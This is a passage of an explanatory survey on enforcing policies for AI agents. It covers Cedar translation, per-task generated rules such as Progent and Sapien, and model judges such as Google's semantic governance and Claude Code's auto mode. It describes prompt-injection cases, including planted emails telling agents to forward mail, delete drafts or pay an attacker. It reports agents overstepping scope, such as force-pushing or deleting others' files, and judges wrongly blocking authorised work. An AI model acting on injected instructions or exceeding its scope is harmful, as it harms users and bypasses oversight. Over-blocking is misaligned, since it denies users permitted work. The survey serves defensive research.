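Frank Dickson, an analyst at Dickson Research, welcomes the checking but argues in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) that proving a rulebook consistent mathematically does not prove it right. Dickson adds that most companies keep their policy in folders, in the memories of a few long-serving employees, or in unwritten exceptions.

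### A second model as critic

Mondl and colleagues, from the security company Sondera, add a check on meaning. Their pipeline sends each draft to two critics. The hard critic is Cedar's own software, which checks for syntax errors, names missing from the schema, contradictions and rules with no effect. The soft critic is a language model that compares the rules with the original text and scores them against a rubric. Both return the problems they find to the model that writes the rules.

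Unlike a parser, the soft critic can flag a rule that is well-formed but wrong, though it can also make mistakes. In the experiments, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rules and Gemini 2.5 Flash criticised them. Two models from the same family may well misread a sentence in the same way.

Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on the 88-rule medical policy. Hong and colleagues had written that policy, with help from GPT-5.2, for MedAgentBench, a test suite in which agents work with electronic patient records. Hong and colleagues also reported how often agents broke the 23 rules they had hand-coded. Mondl and colleagues replayed recordings of agents' runs through Cedar and counted the runs with at least one call that the translated rules would block.

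| Tasks | Agent's tools | Runs that broke Hong and colleagues' 23 rules | Runs that Cedar blocked | Cedar's blocks among runs that tried to change a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Raw web requests | 39.0% | 30.3% | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary | Tools with fixed inputs | 23.0% | 57.7% | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary | Fixed inputs plus the 23 rules | 0.0% | 55.7% | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | Raw web requests | 78.0% | 72.0% | 34 of 34 |
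| Adversarial | Tools with fixed inputs | 62.0% | 82.0% | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial | Fixed inputs plus the 23 rules | 0.0% | 85.7% | 32 of 32 |

The two percentages in the third row count violations of different rules, so the row doesn't show that, in 55.7% of runs, translation caught violations that hand-coding had missed. The 0% means that no run broke any of the 23 rules, as expected, since software was enforcing them. The 55.7% comes from a larger set of rules, so those blocks concern requirements that the hand-coded version never tried to enforce.

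Not all of that larger set came from translation. Mondl and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 copy further constraints from Hong and colleagues' server code, because the policy text didn't contain them. Of the 29 rules that blocked anything in the replays, 14 came from that code. Cedar's block rate is higher than the earlier violation rate in four of the six settings but lower with raw web requests, although Mondl and colleagues write that it is consistently higher because their rules cover more.

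The last column shows that on ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved, Cedar blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a patient's record. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before making a change. The agents in the recordings could not respond to a refusal, but a live agent might have asked for confirmation and continued. The blocks may therefore reflect real violations, rules stricter than the policy, or missing steps that an agent could easily have added. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy the engine enforced, but did not test whether agents could still do their work. They warn that developers tend to switch off protections that get in the way too much.

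### AutoCedar's floors and ceilings

In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) argue that a solver can only check a policy against something definite, and that ordinary requirements are not definite enough. They therefore work out what the requirements mean before anyone writes the policy. Their system, AutoCedar, comes from the same research group as RAISE and also uses floor and ceiling checks. It builds these checks from small statements that a reviewer, either a person or a language model, approves one at a time.

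In the main example, a musician shares an album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download any track, but nobody may download a track while it is under embargo. Fans may stream only released tracks. The app refuses every other request.

A model first proposes the schema. In this run, it linked each track to an album, each album to a band and each band to a list of members, so a rule could test whether a user belonged to the album's band. If it had given each user a role such as "band member" instead, a member of any band could have downloaded the album. None of the later checks could have detected this problem, because they all use the schema's vocabulary.

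The model then lists the ways a request can qualify. For downloads, the requester can be in the band or be the producer, and the embargo restricts both. The reviewer checks this structure because sentences can be ambiguous here too. "The producer may also download any track" could mean that a band member must also be the producer, though that reading is unlikely.

Finally, the model writes one short Cedar condition for each sentence. Let *m* mean that the user is in the album's band, *p* that the user is the producer, and *e* that the track is under embargo. Once the reviewer has approved these conditions, ordinary software combines them. The floors are:

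*m* ∧ ¬*e* and *p* ∧ ¬*e*

where ¬ means "not". The ceiling joins the two floors with "or":

(*m* ∧ ¬*e*) ∨ (*p* ∧ ¬*e*)

If *L* is the set of requests in at least one floor, *U* is the set inside the ceiling, and *R* is the set that the finished policy allows, the solver checks that

*L* ⊆ *R* ⊆ *U*

The policy must allow everything in *L* and nothing outside *U*. *L* and *U* are equal in this example because the musician wrote that the app should refuse everything else, so only one set of allowed downloads meets both requirements. Without that sentence, AutoCedar would prompt the reviewer to say whether the list of permitted downloaders was complete. If the reviewer answered no, *U* would keep only the embargo condition, ¬*e*, and would admit more requests. The policy could then either allow or refuse a sound engineer who wanted a track that was not under embargo.

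Only now does a model write the policy. For downloads, it produced:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"downloadTrack", resource)
when { resource.album.band.members.contains(principal) };

permit (principal, action == Action::"downloadTrack", resource)
when { principal.isProducer };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"downloadTrack", resource)
when { resource.underEmbargo };
```

To show what happens after a mistake, Vatsa and colleagues deleted the prohibition by hand. The solver returned a counterexample in which a producer outside the band downloads a track under embargo. AutoCedar sends the model such a counterexample with an instruction to tighten the policy. When a floor check fails, the instruction is to loosen it. Without this instruction, a model that is told only that a check failed may loosen a policy that already allows too much. On 100 benchmark tasks with the target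 already supplied, GPT-5.5 produced a passing policy for 84 in one attempt, 94 when it could retry with the solver's raw output, and all 100 when it could retry with AutoCedar's messages.

The policy above passed every check, but it probably contains a misreading. `principal.isProducer` is true of any producer, so someone who has only produced other people's records may download this album. The schema avoided this problem for band members. Vatsa and colleagues use the producer condition to illustrate how corrections work. The reviewer withdraws approval of that condition, the model rewrites it to refer to this album's producer, and the other approvals stand. But in the actual run, a language model acted as the reviewer and approved the original condition.

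Vatsa and colleagues measured accuracy on 200 cases, each with a reference policy that a conventional program had compiled from a structured specification. With GPT-6-Luna, AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote Cedar directly. AutoCedar failed to finish three cases. In the other 19, the policy satisfied AutoCedar's target, but the target was wrong. Seventeen of those policies were too permissive because the target's floors required them to allow requests the reference denied.

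All of the errors came from the targets, partly because of how AutoCedar works. Vatsa and colleagues point out that joining the floors together always gives a policy that meets a target AutoCedar has calculated. So almost all the difficulty is in getting the floors and ceilings right.

A model also wrote the prose for the 200 cases. Vatsa and colleagues note that this prose is more explicit than real requirements, so they also tried three sets of existing requirements, for course registration, conference reviewing and medical records. They derived 316 requests with known answers from these sets. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 correctly. It did worst on medical records, where its schema was too generic to keep distinctions the rules depended on. None of these experiments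 tested AutoCedar with people approving the statements, the version that would best support the claim that the target reflects someone's intent.

### Translating the rule back

Reviewing every statement takes effort, and most organisations have no reference policy to compare with. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a check that needs neither a review of every statement nor a reference policy. A model translates the original sentence into a formula, translates the formula back into prose, and then translates that prose into a second formula. Each step is a separate call without memory of the others, so the model cannot copy the first formula when it writes the second. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

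Amrollahi and colleagues tried this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. On the first pass, the two formulas agreed for between 45% and 67% of rules, depending on the model and the legal code. When they disagreed, a model tried to identify which translation was wrong, then redid that step and everything after it. Up to three such repairs raised agreement to between 79% and 86%.

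The repairs aim at agreement, which is useful only if it indicates that a formula is faithful to the original rule. To test this, Amrollahi and colleagues used another language model to compare each original rule with the prose translated back from its formula. Across all the repair methods, the model judged the prose to contradict the original or have no clear relation to it for 16% of rules that passed the solver's check and 29% of rules that failed. Because the comparison model is unreliable on legal text, one researcher also judged 25 formulas by hand without knowing the solver's result. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful, but so were eight of the 11 that had failed. Failing the check is therefore weak evidence that a formula is wrong, since the error may have occurred in the translation back.

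Passing it can be misleading for a different reason, which the accounts agent's payment rule illustrates. Suppose the finance director meant the narrow reading, in which the office network lifts only the need for approval, and the first translation takes the broad one:

(*b* ∧ *a*) ∨ *n*

where *b* again stands for business hours, *a* for an approved invoice and *n* for the office network. A good translation back into prose would be: "The agent may pay approved invoices in business hours, and any invoice at any time from the office network." This sentence is not ambiguous, so the second formula will also be (*b* ∧ *a*) ∨ *n*, and the solver will report that the two are equivalent. The ambiguity disappeared in the first step, and the check compares only what came afterwards. Amrollahi and colleagues give the similar case of a first translation that drops a condition. The prose then lacks the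 condition too, and so does the second formula.

Another option is to translate the original sentence into a formula twice, separately, and compare the results. Amrollahi and colleagues describe earlier work on mathematics in which a model generates several formalisations and the system selects one partly by how well they agree. With the payment rule, one translation might take the narrow reading and the other the broad one, which would reveal the ambiguity. But if models usually prefer the broad reading, both translations will probably take it.

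The translated prose may help a person more than it helps the solver. A director who reads "any invoice at any time from the office network" has a fair chance of noticing that nobody intended this. AutoCedar's reviewer likewise sees each condition in plain English next to its source sentence.

### Translating an intent or completing it

People who want models to write the rules disagree about what they are giving the model. AWS describes its Dogwood tool as a translator, best for organisations that already have their rules in prose, which leaves only "transcription rather than design". Vatsa and colleagues describe AutoCedar as completing intent, and cite a survey of 228 companies in which incomplete or hidden requirements were the problem named most often.

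One reason to treat the document as finished is that a compliance team has approved it, and a tool that adds to it is in effect making policy. If a sentence is vague, the team can correct it, and staff and agents will continue to follow the same text. Answering questions also takes people's time, which matters to a lender with thousands of policies.

But a formal rule gives an answer for every request in its schema, including requests that the original sentence left undecided. AWS gives the example of a limit of three transfers per hour, which could mean three by each caller or three from each account. Dogwood can express both, so the translator has to choose one. Translation therefore also fills gaps in the intent, and nobody may notice unless the tool reports its choice. AWS wants policy authors to settle such questions beforehand, but they may not see the ambiguity, because a sentence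 often seems clear to the person who wrote it.

*AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that AWS chief executive Matt Garman told consulting firms they could help customers establish the rules and context that agents need.

AutoCedar's questions reveal only some of the gaps. They are about whether a list of permitted cases is complete, and they cover only actions that the document allows or restricts. Other actions aren't checked, so the final policy could permit one of them and still pass. Even for the actions covered, a question may not reveal a wish that the document leaves out. The finance director could truthfully confirm that the accounts agent's list of payable invoices is complete without considering whether the agent may pay the same invoice twice.

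It also matters who answers. A language model can reasonably judge whether a condition matches its source sentence, because it can compare the two. But AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to say whether a list is complete only when the document does not settle the matter, so a model would have to guess at an answer the director could give.

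## Third view: rules are generated for each task

Suppose someone asks an agent to refund a person who sent them money last week, and later asks it to summarise their inbox. A fixed rule that forbids payments would block the refund, but one that allows them would let the agent send money while it reads emails that an attacker may have written. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Sapien* to argue that a general-purpose assistant needs rules written for the task at hand. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) had already argued more generally, in *Contextual Agent Security*, that people who write rules in advance cannot foresee every situation, so their rules block too much in some and allow too much in others.

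The problem also affects an agent with only one job. If the finance director asks the accounts agent to pay one invoice, the Cedar rule from the first view still lets it pay every other approved invoice. A fixed rule allows the same requests for every task, even though the director means to allow different ones each time.

The ideal of giving people only the permissions their current task needs dates back to Saltzer and Schroeder's work in 1975, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). The paper argues that organisations settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue a person's permissions before every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when someone assigns the work. In practice that software is a language model, and the designs differ mainly in what the model reads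 and when.

### Writing the policy before the agent starts

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, writes the policy with a separate model, which reads the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted. In the prototype, the trusted context included email addresses and file names but not the text of emails, so an instruction planted in that text can mislead the agent but never reaches the model that writes the policy. The developer has to choose the trusted context carefully, because even an email address is long enough to hold an instruction.

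For each tool, the model decides whether the agent may use it, writes a condition on the values in the call, and gives a reason in plain English. Conventional software then checks every call against the conditions. In one example, Alice asks her agent to answer urgent work emails. The generated policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to addresses at `work.com`, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It bans deletion because the task doesn't involve any.

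The subject condition is a poor match for what Alice wants. It would block a reply to an email with the subject "Server down" or, because the pattern is case-sensitive, "URGENT". But the policy would allow an "urgent" message to a colleague who had never written to her.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks they wrote themselves. The agent finished an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that banned every change. They also planted an email asking the reader to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to another address at the company. With no policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent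 emails. These results are only suggestive, since the attack was a single email and both fixed policies were cruder than what a careful administrator would write.

The exception reflects a limit that Tsai and Bagdasarian call fundamental. If a user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the model has to write the policy without knowing what the email requests.

### Changing the rules during the task

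*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model revise the rules as the agent learns more. In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to do what Alice's email "TODOs for the week" says. The agent reads the email and learns that Alice is asking for a summary of the user's recent emails, to be posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker.

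| What the agent has just learned | Proposed change to the rules | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow a search for Alice's email | Starting policy |
| The to-do list | Also allow reading emails, looking up the Slack account and posting to Slack | Expansion |
| The user's Slack name, "alice" | Allow Slack messages only to "alice" | Narrowing |
| The planted instruction | Also allow sending email, if the model is fooled | Expansion |

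A solver decides the type of each change. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that a policy *P* allows, Progent applies a new policy *P′* automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other change needs approval, so the agent's permissions cannot grow unnoticed, even if an attacker has misled the model that proposes the changes. But the solver puts the second and fourth rows in the same category, so the approver has to work out which change the user wanted and which an attacker wanted. In the tests on AgentDojo, the suite that hides attackers' instructions in tool results, 6% of changes were expansions.

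With GPT-4o, Progent reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved the agent's success at ordinary tasks. The approval step contributed nothing to this result, because Shi and colleagues had set the system to approve every expansion, as a careless user might. Most of the protection came from the first policy: when it could not be changed, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues attribute this to AgentDojo's requests, many of which state their goal clearly, making a policy written from the request alone unusually effective. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

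### Permitted sequences with gaps

The model in Progent has to read tool results, some of which an attacker may have written, before it can propose a change. Sapien avoids most of this by writing rules in advance about results that the agent has not yet seen. A Sapien policy for the request "Pay my Acme invoice" could look like this:

```
list_invoices@inv .
pay_invoice(vendor="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(matches_invoice))
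```

The dot means "then", and `@inv` stores the list of invoices under the name `inv`. `matches_invoice` is a short Python function, written by the same model, that checks the proposed amount against the stored list. The agent therefore can't pay another vendor, make up an amount, or pay before it has read the list. The sequence contains only one payment, so the agent can't pay the invoice twice during this task. However, repeating the request tomorrow could produce a new policy that allows a second payment.

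Some requests can't be planned this way. For "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", Sapien's first policy allows the agent to fetch that page and leaves a gap for later rules. Once the agent has the page, the model writes rules for the tasks listed there, and the software inserts them into the gap. The model is then reading text that somebody else may have edited, which Tiffany and colleagues accept because the user chose to take tasks from the page. An attacker who can edit the page can add a task and get permission for it.

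A policy can also have a judge model check something narrow, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a particular document. An attacker might fool the judge, but the rules about tools, recipients and order would still apply.

Most tests of such systems count how many planted attacks succeed, so the results depend on both the strength of the rules and the agent's own resistance. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, and looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks, depending on the model. A simple list of permitted tools, also generated for each task, ruled out 83% to 87%. The difference was larger on Toolathlon, a suite of longer tasks, where the attacks use tools that the user's task also needs. Sapien's policies ruled out 65% of those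 attacks, and the tool lists ruled out 32%. Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of text, such as false statements in a report that the agent had permission to write.

Sapien's agents finished one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents with no policy. Some failures came from wrong guesses about data the model had never seen. For example, one policy required the hotel name from the user's request, "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury". Generating a policy also took 43 to 100 seconds, while agents without one finished an average task in 12 to 62 seconds.

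### Letting the agent supply the details

Software projects often keep a file of instructions for coding agents, such as "run tests before committing". To commit is to save a set of changes in the project's history. A program can't enforce this instruction until someone specifies which command runs the tests, and that differs between projects. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, found that most of the checkable instructions in 64 projects depended on such details. The agent has usually read the project's files already, so in ActPlane the agent itself writes the rule. Adapted to a project in the Python language, their example becomes:

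```
rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "**/*.py"
```

`pytest` is a common program for running tests, and `exits 0` means it finished without reporting a failure. The rule stops the agent from committing unless the tests have passed since the last change to any Python file. ActPlane enforces the rule in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so it also applies to commits made inside a script that the agent runs. An engine that checks only tool calls would miss those commits. The rule matches commands by name, though, so it would not stop a commit made with different software.

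The agent also has to understand the instruction. If the project's owners meant the full set of tests, this rule is too weak, because `pytest` can exit successfully after testing a single file.

A hijacked agent could write a useless rule or none at all. Zheng and colleagues therefore claim only that these rules help a cooperative agent that makes mistakes. Protection against a hijacked agent has to come from rules loaded before the agent starts.

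### "Pay the bill, like last month"

The main objection to this view is that a user's request often contains too little information to generate a good rule. Yu and colleagues tested this by running Progent's public code on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They compared it with NOMOS, their own system, which compiles a written policy into rules once and applies them to every task.

| | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks finished, no attack | Ordinary tasks finished under attack |
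|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

Nine of the 16 attacks that got past Progent occurred in one task, in which the user asked the agent to pay the bill "like last month". The user didn't name a recipient, so a rule derived from the request cannot specify one, and the rule allows the attacker's account number. Three more attacks succeeded when the user asked the agent to pay a bill in a named file. The other four involved refunds to someone the user identified only through an earlier transaction.

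The written policy that NOMOS compiled allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who already appear in the account's history. That rule blocks the attacker no matter how vague the user's request is. It also blocks the legitimate payment in the bill-file task, because the payee's account number appears only in the file. NOMOS's 0.0% also leaves out eight of 288 attack runs. In those eight, the agent sent an injected payment to someone already in the history, which the policy permits.

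The comparison covers only 16 banking tasks, and Yu and colleagues ran it on their own system. Chance would not easily explain Progent's loss of ordinary task success, but the 8.3-point difference between Progent and NOMOS is not statistically significant. Yu and colleagues also wrote the banking policy and used a small open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, to generate Progent's rules. A stronger model might have written better rules, but it would have had no more information about whom the user meant to pay.

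Fixed rules would probably do worse in some other settings. On AgentDojo's chat tasks, NOMOS's rules reduced ordinary success from 90.5% to 14.3%, because users often want the agent to act on names and links it finds in messages.

A rule about a sequence of calls could handle "like last month" better than a rule about a single call. It could require the agent to read the transaction history and then pay only the account that received last month's payment. Sapien's policy for refunds works similarly. Such a rule doesn't help with the bill file, because the file is the only source for the account number and the attacker can write to it.

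Ambiguous requests are another problem. If the inbox contains emails from two people called Bob and the user says "reply to Bob", Sapien permits a reply to either. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect such cases and ask the user.

### An outer limit that people set

Defenders of generated rules reply that people should set an outer limit and let the model only narrow it. In ActPlane, each agent inherits every rule from the layer above and can add its own, but cannot remove or weaken an inherited rule. An added rule can loosen an inherited one by triggering its `unless` clause, so ActPlane's kernel checker rejects such additions. *ActGov* (2026) similarly combines permissions derived from the user's request with prohibitions that hold for every task.

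Progent also lets people write permanent rules, which it checks before the generated ones. Shi and colleagues state that the combination never allows more than the permanent rules do alone, but their published procedure doesn't guarantee this. If no permanent rule mentions a call, the procedure checks the generated rules, which may allow it, whereas the permanent rules alone would block it by default. The generated rules can therefore allow any call that the permanent rules don't explicitly forbid.

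*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) bases the agent's limits on what the user asks for. Its system, IntentCap, generates short-lived permissions and restricts which source may supply each value. Suppose a user asks the agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report on them in a named online project. Text from the PDFs may go into the report, but only the user's request can supply the project's name. If a PDF contains a hidden instruction to post the report elsewhere, the checker refuses because the request doesn't include that destination. In replays of 3,746 security-related events from other test suites, IntentCap allowed no unsafe action. When the researchers removed the distinction between sources, it wrongly allowed 94% of the events it should have refused. They have not yet tested it against live attacks.

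*Trident* (2026) has the most developed version of the outer limit. In its main example, a user asks an agent to handle a caterer's email about a team event and pay from the team account. Three policies apply to each call:

- An administrator writes the root policy, which covers every task. It allows payments of up to $5,000 to any of three approved vendors, and neither the agent nor the user can change it.
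- A model reads the user's request and writes a ceiling for this task, which allows one payment and a few replies.
- A task policy sets out what the agent may do at each moment. At first it allows no payment, because the agent hasn't identified the vendor.

The administrator also writes templates for rules that need a detail known only later in the task. One template permits a single payment of up to $5,000 to an account θ, provided θ comes from the company's vendor records. The model can select this template and lower the cap, but cannot raise the cap or write a new template. Once the agent has looked up the caterer, conventional software fills in θ. The user can approve an individual call that exceeds the ceiling, but not one that exceeds the root policy.

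An attacker who controls the caterer's email can therefore affect which of the three vendors gets paid, but can't add a fourth. The attacker can also inflate the bill up to the cap, because no trusted record contains the correct amount. On a new set of tasks that depend on what the agent reads, agents using Trident finished 54% to 74% of the tasks while under attack. With a person available to approve calls, none of the tested attacks succeeded.

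An outer limit addresses part of the objection from the banking tests. If NOMOS's rule about known recipients had been the limit and Progent's rules had applied inside it, the attacker's account would have failed the first check. But the combination would have refused every call that either system refuses. Yu and colleagues attribute Progent's drop in success on ordinary tasks to generated rules that were sometimes too narrow, and an outer limit can't widen them.

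Someone still has to write the limit, and it has to suit every task the agent might receive. The rules generated within that limit are also harder to review than permanent ones, because each policy may last only a few minutes. Conseca's written reasons help a reviewer, and a developer can ask users to approve each policy before the task begins. Tsai and Bagdasarian still concede that generated policies are less auditable than those written by experts. They expect developers to combine the two, and to use expert-written rules or ask for confirmation for high-risk actions such as unlocking a door.

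## Fourth view: rules stay in ordinary language and a model applies them

Suppose a company wants its finance agent to send unreleased quarterly results only to people inside the company. A formal rule can check the address on an email, but not whether the text reveals the results. "We're going to beat the forecast comfortably" reveals them without a figure or an attachment. To be safe, the rule's author might have to block every outside email the agent writes after opening the results file, including harmless ones such as lunch invitations. A language model can read each email and distinguish those that reveal the results from those that don't.

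People who hold the fourth view think translating a policy into formal rules loses meaning that a capable model could use. A reader who understands why a rule exists can apply it to cases the author never considered and recognise exceptions that nobody wrote down. Such a reader might even act on wishes the policy leaves out. The finance director in the earlier examples never said that the accounts agent shouldn't pay an invoice twice, but a model that had seen the first payment could still refuse the second.

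This view covers several arrangements. The agent can read the written policy and apply it to its own actions. A separate judge model can decide whether each tool call complies. Or a formal rule can use a model to answer one question and exact checks for everything else.

### Agents that police themselves

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a project's instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. If there isn't one, it reads AGENTS.md, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Developers put security rules in these files, but writing "do not" there doesn't make any software block the action.

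*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares such rules with the product's built-in controls, which can block particular commands, files or web domains. An automatic classifier estimated that these controls could enforce 16.6% of the rules, but human annotators' labels suggest the true share is much lower. The classifier tended to count a rule as enforceable when a control could match only part of it. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns don't inspect. Many of these rules can be enforced only by a model's judgement.

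Agents follow instructions better when they receive them at the right moment. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes CUGA, an IBM agent that stores policies separately and adds the relevant ones to the model's context as a task requires. This raised the success rate of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B from 75% to 100% on 27 insurance tasks and from 49.2% to 82.3% on 26 back-office tasks. These figures count finished tasks, not violations, and part of the gain came from telling the agent which questions to decline and which unreliable tools to avoid. The paper still calls compliance that relies on a model following instructions "inherently probabilistic", so CUGA also pauses for human approval before risky tool calls.

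Developers can also try to build judgement into the model during training. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why the model should behave in certain ways. Anthropic reasoned that a model has to understand the purpose of a principle to apply it well in situations its authors didn't foresee, whereas a rule followed mechanically can defeat its own purpose. It kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases, where predictability matters more. The constitution shapes what Claude tends to do, but it isn't an enforcement mechanism and can't stop a tool call that the model has decided to make.

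### Google's semantic governance policies

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview in November 2026, put the judge outside the agent. Legal or compliance staff write rules in plain English, which Google Cloud's documentation says are "not translated to a special-purpose policy language". A check has five steps:

1. The agent sends its conversation to a language model, which replies with a proposed tool call.
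2. A gateway intercepts the reply before it reaches the agent and looks up the rules for that agent.
3. The gateway sends the judge model the proposed call, the rules and the conversation so far. The judge also gets descriptions of the available tools.
4. The judge checks whether the call matches what the user asked for, and whether it complies with the rules.
5. If the call passes both checks, the reply continues to the agent unchanged. Otherwise the gateway replaces it with a denial and a reason, so the agent never receives the call.

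The check against the user's request works even if nobody has written any rules. It is meant to catch prompt injection, which can make an agent do something the user never wanted without breaking any company rule. An administrator can turn the check off.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, describes Google's example of a finance agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one policy allows quarterly results to be sent only to company addresses before the earnings release, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The judge allows an email to the company's controller but denies one to an outside investor with a copy to a personal Gmail account. In another test, the agent opens a planning document that contains a hidden instruction to delete draft forecasts. The policy doesn't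 mention deletion, but the judge blocks it because the user never asked for it.

This policy depends on the date of the earnings release, which isn't in its text. Google advises putting such facts in the agent's instructions, because the judge decides only from the conversation, those instructions and the policies. Someone therefore has to supply true facts for a plain-language rule, just as for a formal one.

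The judge can also accept weaker evidence than a formal rule would. In one of Google Cloud's examples, the policy bans starting a marketing campaign without explicit approval from a manager. The user writes that a named vice-president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the campaign. Google presents this as correct behaviour, but nobody has confirmed the approval with the vice-president. Similarly, a judge could let the accounts agent pay an invoice because the person requesting payment said it was approved. A Cedar rule that tests the invoice's `approved` field would not be affected by that claim.

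Google's advice on wording weakens the argument for leaving rules in ordinary language. Google recommends exact limits instead of words like "reasonable" or "expensive", and warns that "business hours" is undefined without a time zone. AWS gives similar advice to people writing sentences for a model to translate into Cedar. Once an author has replaced "reasonable" with "$50", a formal rule could enforce the limit exactly, so a judge adds little there. A judge is more useful for a phrase like "unreleased quarterly results", which is clear to a person but hard to define in terms of fields.

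Google warns that the judge is probabilistic and its verdicts may vary. It recommends a dry run before enforcement. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* explains that during a dry run, the engine logs its verdict and reasons for every call but blocks nothing. Administrators can then reword rules that would have blocked legitimate work. A dry run is less useful for finding dangerous actions the judge would miss, unless the agent happens to attempt some. Google also tells customers to keep their ordinary access controls.

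### Claude Code's auto mode

Google's pages don't give error rates for its judge. Anthropic has published some for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a judge model approves or blocks actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, most actions never reach the judge. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead automatically. The judge handles shell commands, web requests and other actions that could do more damage.

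The model first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is to block, the same model then reasons through the case before deciding.

| Test set | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
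| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes almost all the unnecessary refusals but lets more bad actions through. The 17% is the figure most relevant to intent, because those actions came from agents that were trying to help and went too far. It is also the least certain, since 17% of 52 is only about nine actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a tidier set of proposed changes. The agent might do this with a force-push, which overwrites the project's recorded history, and the judge would treat the user's request as permission. Anthropic tried changing the judge's instructions, but the drawbacks of each fix outweighed its benefits.

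The alternative is often a person who isn't paying much attention. Users were accepting 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts at the time of that account, and 97% according to Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). For the later article, a research vendor ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

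The testers had nothing at stake in the test environment, which may have made them more careless. Clearly dangerous commands are also easier to judge than a helpful action that goes slightly too far. Anthropic acknowledges that replacing careful human review with auto mode is arguably a step backwards, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Auto mode was nevertheless the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*.

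### Limits that nobody stated

Judges do much worse when the user hasn't said where the limits are. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the judges in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They gave each agent 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded which actions the judge approved. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the benchmark's answer key, the agent could delete only that user's files, but the user hadn't said so. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the judge approved.

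Claude Code's judge approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35. The judges also blocked authorised actions, and Codex's and Qwen Code's blocked a larger share of these than of out-of-scope actions. None of the three showed a statistically significant ability to distinguish the two.

Stronger models didn't help. When Yang and colleagues sent the same requests to a stronger OpenAI model, misses by Codex's judge rose from 77 to 82. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to reduce Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1, but only because it refused all the second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a decision to block. In a separate set of tasks, Opus 5.5 wrongly blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23.

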